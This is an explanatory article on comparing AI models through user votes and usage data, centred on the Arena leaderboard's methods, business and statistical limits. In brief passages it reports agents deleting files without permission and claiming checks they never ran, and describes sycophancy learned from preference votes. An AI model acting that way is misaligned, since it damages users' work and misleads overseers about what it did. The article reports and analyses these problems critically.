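# Comparing frontier AI models by user ratings and usage: what the data show and how far to trust them

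## What it means to compare models by their users

User-based comparisons rank AI models by what people say and do while using them, such as which of two answers they prefer, how they rate a reply, and whether they keep using a model. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text in response to a written request, or prompt. Many can now also write software and use other programs to carry out long tasks. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. User-based rankings became prominent in 2023, after ChatGPT's success prompted a rush of competing models. Investors now value Arena, the best-known ranking site, at $3.1 billion.

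### Tests with and without an answer key

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. GSM-8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math problems. A program compares the model's final answer to each problem with the stored answer and reports the percentage correct. The test costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out Arena's method, classify evaluations by where the prompts come from and by what settles the result. Their examples fall into a grid:

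| | A correct answer settles it | Preference settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Fresh prompts | Weekly programming contests on Codeforces | Arena |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use an AI model to approximate human preference. Only Arena combines new prompts with the verdicts of live users.

Fixed benchmarks draw two main complaints. The first is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions. As LMSYS (2024), the research group that first ran Arena, pointed out, developers train language models on most of the text on the internet. That text may include the test questions, so a high score can reflect memorized answers. The second complaint concerns tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing a letter of condolence or planning a holiday. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *Chatbot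 Arena*, the post that launched the site, that it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended replies.

Having users compare models avoids both problems, since new prompts arrive every day and nobody has to write down the correct answer beforehand. But the procedure doesn't check whether the preferred answer is true. Someone who asks about a drug interaction because they know nothing about the subject can judge only how the answer reads.

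### Four kinds of user signal

A user signal is anything users say or do that observers take as evidence of a model's quality. The blind vote is the most studied kind. A user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user picks the better answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. It also lets people choose models by name, but LMArena (the company's name until January 2026) explained that votes in those modes do not count towards any ranking. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the remaining votes into one score for each AI model.

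An in-product rating is a rating that a user gives while using an ordinary AI product. For example, an office worker asks an assistant to summarise a report, sees that the summary has left out the main figure, and clicks the thumbs-down. The worker knows which product produced the answer and has no second answer to compare it with.

Behavioural signals come from what users do without being asked for their opinion. For example, a programmer might ask an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a file system or a web browser) to fix a bug, then undo its change and type a correction, which is evidence that the fix failed. Accepting the change, downloading the finished file and abandoning the session are also signals, but an abandoned session is ambiguous because the user may have given up or may have got what they wanted.

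A model's usage share is its percentage of all tokens, requests, users or spending on a platform or in a market. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process and generate. A large share can reflect a model's quality, but also its price, its speed, a default setting or an employer's contract.

### Reliability, validity and who is in the data

A comparison is reliable if repeating it or changing it slightly would give the same result, and valid if it measures the property readers think it measures. A comparison can be reliable without being valid. For example, a ranking of models by the average length of their answers would be highly reliable but worthless as a ranking of accuracy. Collecting more votes makes a result more reliable, but the votes still measure only preference.

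Selection bias is error that arises when the users, prompts or sessions observed differ from those of interest. Chiang and colleagues found that 77% of conversations in Arena's data up to January 2024 were in English and 5% were in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. A hospital in Brazil that consulted the ranking would be relying mostly on people unlike its own staff and patients. Arena's users may also be unusual in other ways. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), an article about a competing ranking, described the existing platforms as drawing mostly technology enthusiasts.

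Random assignment means that chance decides which model a person gets. Without it, an apparent difference between models may be a difference between their users. If experienced programmers favour one coding model and beginners another, the first may get fewer complaints because its users write clearer instructions. With random assignment, the two groups of users are alike on average, so a difference in their reactions is evidence of a difference between the models. Arena randomly picks the pair of models for each blind comparison. Companies do something similar in A/B tests, giving each user one of two versions at random and comparing the reactions. Usage shares don't come from random assignment, and neither do ordinary thumbs-up counts when people have picked the model themselves. Random assignment makes a comparison fair among the people who take part, but it doesn't remove selection bias,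 because those people may differ from the users the comparison is meant to describe.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

"Safe" can refer to several properties of a model, and user signals are better evidence about some than others. A hazardous capability is an ability that could cause grave harm if used, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities in software or helping to design a weapon. Propensity is how often a model actually behaves in a certain way. In October 2026 Arena published an Alignment Index, which compares misconduct in agent sessions, and reported cases in which models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. Any agent with access to a file system can delete files, so the relevant measure is how often it does so unasked. A safeguard is a refusal, filter or limit meant to stop a model from helping someone cause harm.

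The distinction matters because each property can change without the others changing. Adding a filter doesn't remove the underlying capability, and anyone who gets around the filter can still use that capability. Users may notice an agent's misconduct when a file disappears, and they may find a safeguard annoying and vote against the model that refused. But they will seldom see a hazardous capability, because few people ask for anything that would reveal it. In Arena's early data, an automatic content filter flagged 3% of requests as unsafe, and that category covers far more than weapons and hacking.

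### When the measure becomes the target

Developers also use human preferences to train models. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the second model. This means a model can be trained on the same sort of judgement that is later used to grade it. Economists call the danger here Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

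On 2 October 2026 Arena described a training method for image generators that combined 5 million Arena votes with written criteria. The method raised an existing model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own ranking of image generators. The rise may well mean that people like the new pictures better, but it is weak evidence of anything beyond that, because votes on Arena were used both to train the model and to rank it. The stakes are higher with text. If voters tend to reward flattery or confident error, training on their votes will teach a model to produce it, and the model will then rise in the ranking. Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Laboratories can also get such data easily. Under its 2024 policy, LMSYS shared with each model provider the data that contained its own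 model's answers.

### Arena's growth and its customers

Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, working under the name LMSYS, opened the site as Chatbot Arena on 24 April 2023. Nine days later, Zheng and colleagues published the first ranking, based on 4,700 votes and covering nine models with openly available weights. Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had built, came first. The votes were blind, so this is no sign of favouritism, but LMSYS was ranking its own model from the start.

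By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, including the leading commercial ones. According to LMArena (2025), it had evaluated over 400 models by April 2025, and more than 300 of its evaluations had taken place before the model's release. That month the founders formed a company. In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models fare with the site's users. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and changed its name to Arena.

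In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported over 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors as of June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the number of blind comparisons at only "more than 10 million", which is hard to reconcile with the company's figure. Even by the company's count, users cast only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This ratio isn't a response rate, because some conversations were with a single model and gave users nothing to compare, but it does show that much of the site's use produces no vote.

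By then Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, up from about $30 million around the turn of the year. That figure is projected from recent sales, and customers have not committed to a year of payments. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that studies private companies, the laboratories pay by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use, and the voters are unpaid. On 8 October 2026 Arena announced a further $200 million in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

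Arena thus earns its money from companies whose products it ranks. When the founders incorporated, LMArena promised that the ranking would never favour or disfavour any provider, and argued that the business depended on neutrality. This argument has some merit, since laboratories would have little reason to pay for a ranking that nobody believed. When it launched the paid service, LMArena also committed to using one method for all models, reserving a sizable portion of the sampling for publicly available and open-source ones, offering flexible prices to non-profit institutions, and providing a free public ranking.

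These are the company's own commitments, and they mostly cover how it treats a model once the model is on the site. A rich customer can still buy more testing than a poor one and learn more from it. The private testing of model variants before release, which has drawn the sharpest criticism of Arena, raises the same problem. Arena also sells more when laboratories test more, and it has reason to keep its largest customers happy. None of this shows that Arena has altered a score for money, but it does mean that readers need evidence from outside the company, and that openness about data and methods is more useful to them than promises.

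Yupp, a rival to Arena, attracted many users but failed as a business. It also offered the public free access to many models and sold evaluations to laboratories. It raised $33 million and drew 1.3 million users in under a year, according to 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, a Chinese report on failed AI products. Some laboratories paid for the service, but too few customers wanted it, and Yupp announced its closure in March 2026. Infinity Compliance quoted Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, explaining that "the future is not just models but agentic systems." On this view, votes on single chat replies matter less once models spend hours working with tools. But Arena's revenue more than tripled over roughly the same months, so there was still a market for crowd judgements. Arena's head start may explain Yupp's failure just as well as the shift to agents does. Arena also moved towards agents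 around May 2026, when it opened Agent Mode, in which users give models long tasks. By June, Agent Mode was handling over 5 million turns a month.

### Who consults the rankings

Before laboratories release a new model, they want to know how the public will respond to it and where it loses to competitors. Companies choosing a model cannot tell from benchmark scores which one they would be comfortable offering to their customers. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) describes this as the gap in which Arena built its business. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reckoned that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by Arena's scores.

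User ratings appeal to public officials as independent evidence. Much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from the company that made it, so a government deciding which systems need closer scrutiny has reason to look for another source. Arena now presents itself as such a source. In its October 2026 announcement, as reported in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), it argued that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use.

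That is a much larger claim than the site's original one, that people can say which of two answers they like better. The larger claim holds only if votes, ratings, behaviour and usage track truthfulness, misconduct, safeguards and hazardous capabilities, so that a model can't rise on all four signals while getting worse on those safety properties.

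## How votes become a ranking

Arena calculates its ranking from a list of results, each naming two models and the one the user preferred. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments that compare things two at a time. The method gives each AI model a score and predicts how often one will beat another from the difference between their scores. This takes the strength of opponents into account, whereas a plain count of wins would favor models that mostly met weak ones. Arena's *FAQ* says Arena chose the method for its long record with paired comparisons, its speed, and the ease of adding other factors, such as the length and formatting of answers, which style control accounts for.

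### From votes to scores

Suppose model A has the score a and model B has the score b. The chance that a user prefers A's answer is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%.

To find the scores, a computer starts with a guess and calculates the probability the formula gives to the actual winner of each vote. The penalty for that vote is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.22 if the winner had an 80% chance and 1.61 if it had a 20% chance. The computer then adjusts all the scores together to minimize the total penalty. This is logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row of data with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Models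 that were never compared directly still get comparable scores, because their results against shared opponents link them.

Arena began with a different method, the Elo system from chess. After each game, Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is more surprising. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits human players, who improve and decline. LMSYS found that the ratings swung considerably and at first steadied them by averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023 it switched to Bradley-Terry, where the order of the votes doesn't matter. Arena has kept only Elo's range of numbers, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), though people still call its ratings "Elo scores".

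### Rating points and a worked example

The raw scores are small numbers, so Arena stretches them onto the chess scale. For a gap of d rating points, the expected win rate of the higher model is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 100 points thus means a win rate of 64%, and a gap of 400 means 91%. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and call it "purely cosmetic". (The factor of 400 goes with powers of ten. Scores from the formula with e need a factor of about 174.)

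*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed these models at the top of the text ranking for 31 August to 6 September 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Rating points | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | ±5 | 27,189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 | ±4 | 72,099 |
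| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 | ±11 | 2,906 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 | ±4 | 60,103 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 | ±10 | 3,240 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 | ±3 | 76,015 |

The first two models are 2 points apart, so by the formula users should prefer Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 (High) 50.3% of the time.

Establishing so small a lead would take at least about 116,000 direct votes between the two models. When two models are nearly even, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of votes, and it takes about 116,000 votes to shrink that margin to the size of the lead, 0.29 percentage points. Fable 5 had 27,189 votes in all, against every opponent. A gap of 30 rating points, which means a win rate of 54.3%, needs only about 520 direct votes. Both figures are minimums, since a test of that size would miss a real lead about half the time.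 An 80% chance of detecting the lead takes roughly twice as many votes.

Besides direct meetings between the two models, Arena uses their votes against other opponents as indirect evidence. The published intervals already include that evidence, and they are wider than the gap between the two models. In September, nobody could tell from Arena's votes which model was ahead, and the answer would hardly have mattered to a user choosing between them.

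### How sure the order is

One way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap. A computer draws a new list of votes at random from the real list, allowing repeats, fits the scores again, and does this many times. A model's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores. The other way is a formula called the "sandwich" estimator, which calculates the likely spread directly from the scatter of the votes. Chiang and colleagues tried both in simulations and chose the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. LMArena later published its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, which also uses a formula instead of the bootstrap. With either method, halving an interval's width takes about four times as many votes.

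Arena shows the uncertainty in the order with a "rank spread", which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. In the September table, Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512. No model's interval lay wholly above that, and five others in the top ten had upper limits above 1502, so its spread was first to sixth. Fable 5.1 (Max), with fewer than 3,000 votes, could have ranked anywhere from first to eleventh or lower.

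Arena cautiously treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Opus 4.6 without the high setting had an interval of 1495 to 1501, entirely below Fable 5's, but its best possible rank was second, so the two still counted as tied. The plain rank column shows no ties. At the end of November, for example, IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) third and Muse Wonder (Max) fourth, though both had 1512 points.

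These intervals measure only random variation in the votes. Chiang and colleagues checked that their intervals contained the true scores as often as they should, but only on simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. When real votes don't follow the formula, the sandwich method's intervals are still valid, but only for the scores that the same fit would produce with unlimited votes of the same kind.

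### What the formula takes for granted

Giving each model a single score treats quality as one scale for every task. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. On the chess scale, those win rates correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gap between the two models in an overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how many people ask about code.

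The formula also assumes that a given gap in scores predicts the same win rate for every pair of models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024, letting the effect of a score gap differ between related and unrelated models. With ties left out, a gap between versions of the same model had 1.37 times the effect the formula predicts, which raises an expected win rate of 70% to 76%. For different sizes of model in the same generation, the multiplier was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

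This is probably because near-copies give similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. The error matters most to a laboratory checking whether its new version beats the old one. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, the order of the models barely changed, so it matters much less to someone using the overall ranking.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that each AI model stays the same, but companies can change a model without changing its name. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had counted as one, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies a 57% win rate for the older version against the newer one. LMSYS could not at first explain the gap. Users might have preferred the older version, but the mix of users and prompts might also have changed, and the older version had left the site before newer rivals arrived. LMSYS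 brought the March version back to collect votes under the same conditions, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still doing well.

### When voters disagree

The formula does not account for who cast each vote. This does little harm if voters differ only by random noise that affects all models alike. But when voters want different things, fitting the formula combines their preferences by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

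Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited votes and every pairing equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options. The result follows because the fit makes predicted wins equal actual wins, as mentioned above. When all models meet the same opponents equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

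Suppose that 55% of voters rank three models A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. With equal numbers of each pairing, the results are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B wins | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C wins | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to B. Fitting the formula to these results puts B about 92 points ahead of A and predicts that B will win 63% of their meetings, but B actually wins 45%. If C leaves the site and no voter changes their mind, A moves to first place with a lead of about 35 points. Even a hundred million votes would not fix this, because they would make the intervals around the scores very narrow without changing the scores.

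B may be the better choice for a company that must give everyone the same assistant, because every voter ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. But most voters prefer A to B, the opposite of what a reader might infer from the ranking. A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, lists passing over such winners among the known faults of the Borda count. The result also depends on C. Fleisig and colleagues stress that votes between two other models can change a model's rank, which dishonest developers can exploit.

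Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students, and the majority's slight preference outweighs the minority's great need. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. An online ranking has the same gap, because a vote from a user who barely cares counts as much as one from a user who would have lost a job over a wrong answer.

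### Ties, cycles and uneven pairings

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, which pulls scores together. Suppose one model wins 40% of its matchups with another, loses 20% and ties 40%. With ties counted this way, its win rate is 60% and it leads by about 70 points. Without the ties, it would have won two-thirds of the matchups and led by about 120. An expected win rate on Arena therefore includes half the ties and is not the share of users who preferred one model's answer.

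Roger Davidson's 1970 model of paired comparison instead gives ties their own probability. Bakshi and colleagues used it to separate how often two AI models tie from how lopsided the remaining votes are. In Arena's data, versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes and unrelated models in 35%. The researchers' proposed correction, with four to six extra parameters, predicted new votes better than plain Bradley-Terry, mostly because it handled ties.

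If each model has a single score, the scores cannot reproduce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The early results in Chiang and colleagues' paper contain a cycle in which the open model Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 in 51% of votes, GPT-3.5 beat Claude 2.1 in 51%, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral in 52%. But each pairing had only between 351 and 869 votes, so chance can easily explain the whole cycle. Bakshi and colleagues also found that methods that allow cycles were almost no better than single scores at predicting unseen votes. There is therefore little sign that cycles distort Arena's order.

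Uneven pairing is a more practical problem. Arena deliberately shows some pairs of models more often than others, choosing those where votes will reduce uncertainty most. As a result, among twelve models tabulated by Chiang and colleagues, Arena had 3,053 votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 2.1, but only 30 for some other pairs. In their simulations, random pairing needed 54% more votes than Arena's adaptive method to estimate head-to-head win rates equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores.

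How often each pair of models is compared can change which model ranks first. In the three-model example, B ranks first because it easily beats C. If B and C were compared less than one-eighth as often as the other two pairs, an unadjusted fit would put A first, even with the same voters and opinions. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in the training of language models that predict the outcomes of events. When the options for comparison came mostly from a model's own predictions, the fitted order differed from the Borda count order in 107 of 153 conditions.

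To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. Rare pairings therefore count for more, and the fit is meant to approximate the result of equal pairing. Arena-Rank also has a reweighting step for models with few votes. Reweighting can add noise, since a heavy weight on 30 votes also magnifies the chance variation in them. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several rating systems by fitting each to part of two sets of votes, one from Arena, and testing it on the rest. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had equal numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo that video-game leagues use, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

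### Why the scores are relative

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction. Each ranking sets its own zero point by convention, so a model can score higher in a ranking where it places lower. In mid-November 2026, according to IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon (High) came first in the text ranking with 1527 points and fourth, with 1769 points, in the ranking for building web pages.

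For the same reason, scores can't measure absolute progress. If every model became twice as useful but users' relative preferences didn't change, the scores would stay the same. Scores also don't show when both answers in a comparison were bad.

A model's score can fall without the model becoming worse. Claude Fable 5 had 1509 points at the start of August, according to IT之家's table for that week, 1507 in early September and 1504 in mid-November. Over the same period, its votes rose from 17,799 to 45,315 and its interval narrowed from ±6 to ±4. The drop of 5 points is small enough that the August and November intervals overlap. The model still fell from first place to sixth, because five newcomers to the top ten were above it in November.

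Comparisons over years need still more care. GPT-4 Turbo led Arena's table in December 2023 with 1217 points, 310 fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon had in November 2026. Taken at face value, that gap implies that the newer model would win 86% of direct votes. This estimate is reliable only if the zero point, voters, prompts and scoring rules stayed the same for three years, and at least the scoring rules changed. Even if none of them had changed, the estimate would show how often people prefer the newer model's answers, not how many more tasks it can do.

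### Other ways to count

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, offers alternatives to the Borda count, but each lacks some desirable property.

Majority rule would rank A first in the three-model example. But it can fail to produce an order when preferences form a cycle, and it needs votes comparing every pair of models directly. Fleisig and colleagues count about 300 models on Arena's live ranking, which makes 44,850 pairs. Collecting 520 votes per pair, enough to detect a 30-point gap, would take about 23 million votes. Bradley-Terry needs far fewer because it infers most results from shared opponents.

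Ranking models separately for each kind of prompt removes some of the disagreement. A programmer and a novelist can each use the ranking that suits their work. But each ranking is based on fewer votes, so its uncertainty intervals are wider, and people can still disagree about the same prompt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single list of options but estimate a range of scores for each, which distinguishes an option that divides people from one that everyone finds mediocre. They tested this on the kind of model that developers use to score answers during training. Half of their data came from people judging helpfulness and half from people judging harmlessness. When they used the low end of the range, a harmful answer ranked above a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 25.1% using ordinary scores. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness fell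 from 68.2% to 66.2%. Anyone building a public ranking this way would have to choose openly between sorting by the middle of the range and sorting by the low end, whereas a single score hides that choice.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) aims instead for a top group that leaves no large minority out. It uses an existing condition called local stability, which requires that, for a top group of k models, no more than 1/k of users prefer any one outside model to every model in the group. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. Bradley-Terry's top three are a, b and c, the three that the minority likes least. This group violates local stability because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is over the limit of one-third.

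Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 prompt categories in Arena data. Bradley-Terry's top four and top five failed the condition when users stayed close to their category's ranking, and the top five also failed it when users' tastes varied moderately. The two methods they propose met the condition for every length of list. The simulation gives each user one fixed order of preference, so it doesn't represent people who prefer one model for code and another for letters.

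Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. Its ceiling on the neglected share is at least 16 times the limit. For a top ten, the limit is 10%, so the ceiling is at least 160% and rules nothing out. A ranking that serves minorities no longer shows which model wins most often, since f could enter the top three while losing to every other model by 60 to 40. The site would also have to ask each person for a series of comparisons, choosing each new pair based on earlier answers, and a longer protected list would require more comparisons. Up to January 2024, Arena's users had cast fewer than three votes each on average.

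## Public blind votes: who votes, on what, and what wins

Every Arena score depends on who voted and what they asked. Arena has released several samples of its votes, and researchers have used them to study which subjects people ask about, how model rankings differ by subject, and what winning answers have in common.

### The voters

Arena's voters are unpaid and found the site themselves. Unlike a polling firm's panel, they are not selected to match a wider population. In return for their votes, they get free use of models that can be expensive elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and that this could bias the results.

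The audience has grown a great deal since then. Sacra's *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs* reports that it doubled in the first half of 2026. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*, a guide by a chatbot vendor, repeats Arena's statement that its users come from 150 countries. Neither figure shows who votes. The public vote records give the language and category of each prompt but not the voter's country, age or occupation, so nobody outside Arena can check whether hobbyists still dominate.

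Arena publishes eight rankings named after occupational fields, such as Medicine & Healthcare. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena sorts prompts, not people, into these fields. A tenant's question about a lease and a lawyer's question about precedent can both fall under Legal & Government.

Most people vote only a few times. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an early release of votes from 13,383 users, only 115 of whom had voted at least 25 times. Those 115 had asked an average of 59 different questions each.

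In 2026 Arena began to count votes from people who come to chat with a model of their choice. Since March it has turned 10% of those chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the votes. These users bring longer, harder prompts and more code. Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left, whereas in Jung and colleagues' sample of votes from 2025 the left-hand answer won 35.8% of the time and the right-hand one 36.7%. It also found that a model did better if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases with extra terms in the Bradley-Terry fit.

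### The prompts

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. A language model described each prompt's topic in a few words, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters and arranged these under broader headings, partly by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. The share is similar in Arena's own categories, where the software and IT ranking contained 3.1 million of the 9.2 million text votes on 22 November 2026.

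Chiang and colleagues had called the earlier prompts diverse because the largest of the 600 clusters held only 1% of the prompts. Both descriptions can be true, since dozens of small clusters can belong to the same broad subject.

Early conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes compared one reply from each model. The average prompt had 95 tokens, or roughly 70 English words. Arena classes about a third of prompts as "hard" and only 5.5% as "expert", a category that requires deep reasoning and a specific question.

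Some prompts are not real requests. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these, although the two replies often barely differed. Another 205 prompts asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a test question that circulates among users. If a developer teaches its model that one answer, the model gains votes without getting better at anything else. Since July 2025 Arena has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes submitted. It also drops votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%.

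### How the mix of prompts changes the order

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of coding votes and 45% of writing votes, and people ask about nothing else. If coding makes up a fifth of the votes, A's overall win rate is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%

and B ranks higher. If coding makes up three fifths, the rate is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54%

and A ranks higher, though neither model has changed and no voter has changed their mind. In rating points, A goes from 14 behind to 28 ahead. The two models tie when coding makes up exactly a third of the votes, which happens to be close to the actual share of software prompts on Arena.

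The real rankings show similar reversals. The table gives models' places on 22 November 2026 in the overall text ranking, Arena's creative-writing ranking (1.5 million votes) and the software ranking.

| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | below 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 11 | 5 |
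| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | below 15 | below 15 | 11 |

A novelist and a programmer could reasonably choose different models from this table, but they shouldn't put much weight on small differences. Claude Fable 5.2 led the creative-writing ranking by 4 points that day, down from 9 in Arena's table two days earlier.

Jung and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of models in each of 53 subjects matched the overall ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Home maintenance and applied engineering scored above 0.93, while web page design scored 0.70 and data processing 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the sample ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Chance lowers the match in subjects with few votes, but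 it can't plausibly explain MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics.

Chance makes first place less reliable in the smallest rankings. In December 2025 the French version of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 51,497 votes, about 1% of the total for all languages. Its leader, a model from xAI, had 377 votes and an interval of ±33 points, and could have ranked anywhere from first to 23rd. Six days later LMArena's French table without style control had a different leader, a model from Baidu with 179 votes.

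Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of their 115 active voters. The average correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, which is close to none, and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people. But someone who votes 59 times on 20 models sees each model only about six times, so much of a personal ranking is noise. The large gap between the two methods' results on the same votes also suggests noise. The study makes it likely that tastes differ, but it can't show by how much.

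### Length, formatting and tone

By 2024 many people suspected that some models were winning votes because of how their answers looked. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, had ranked near the top, above models that most specialists thought were better. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, examined the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and to Claude's more frequent refusals.

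LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control in response. It adds terms for differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …))

Here a and b are the scores of the two models, as before. Each z is one difference in style between the two answers, and each g is the weight that voters give to it. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

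An extra 20 tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than when they have 520 and 500 (0.02). LMSYS did the same for the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, then rescaled all four differences so that their weights could be compared.

The computer fits the scores and the weights together from the same votes. If longer answers tend to win, whichever model wrote them, the weight for length rises. A model that usually writes the longer answer then gets a lower adjusted score unless it wins more often than length alone would predict.

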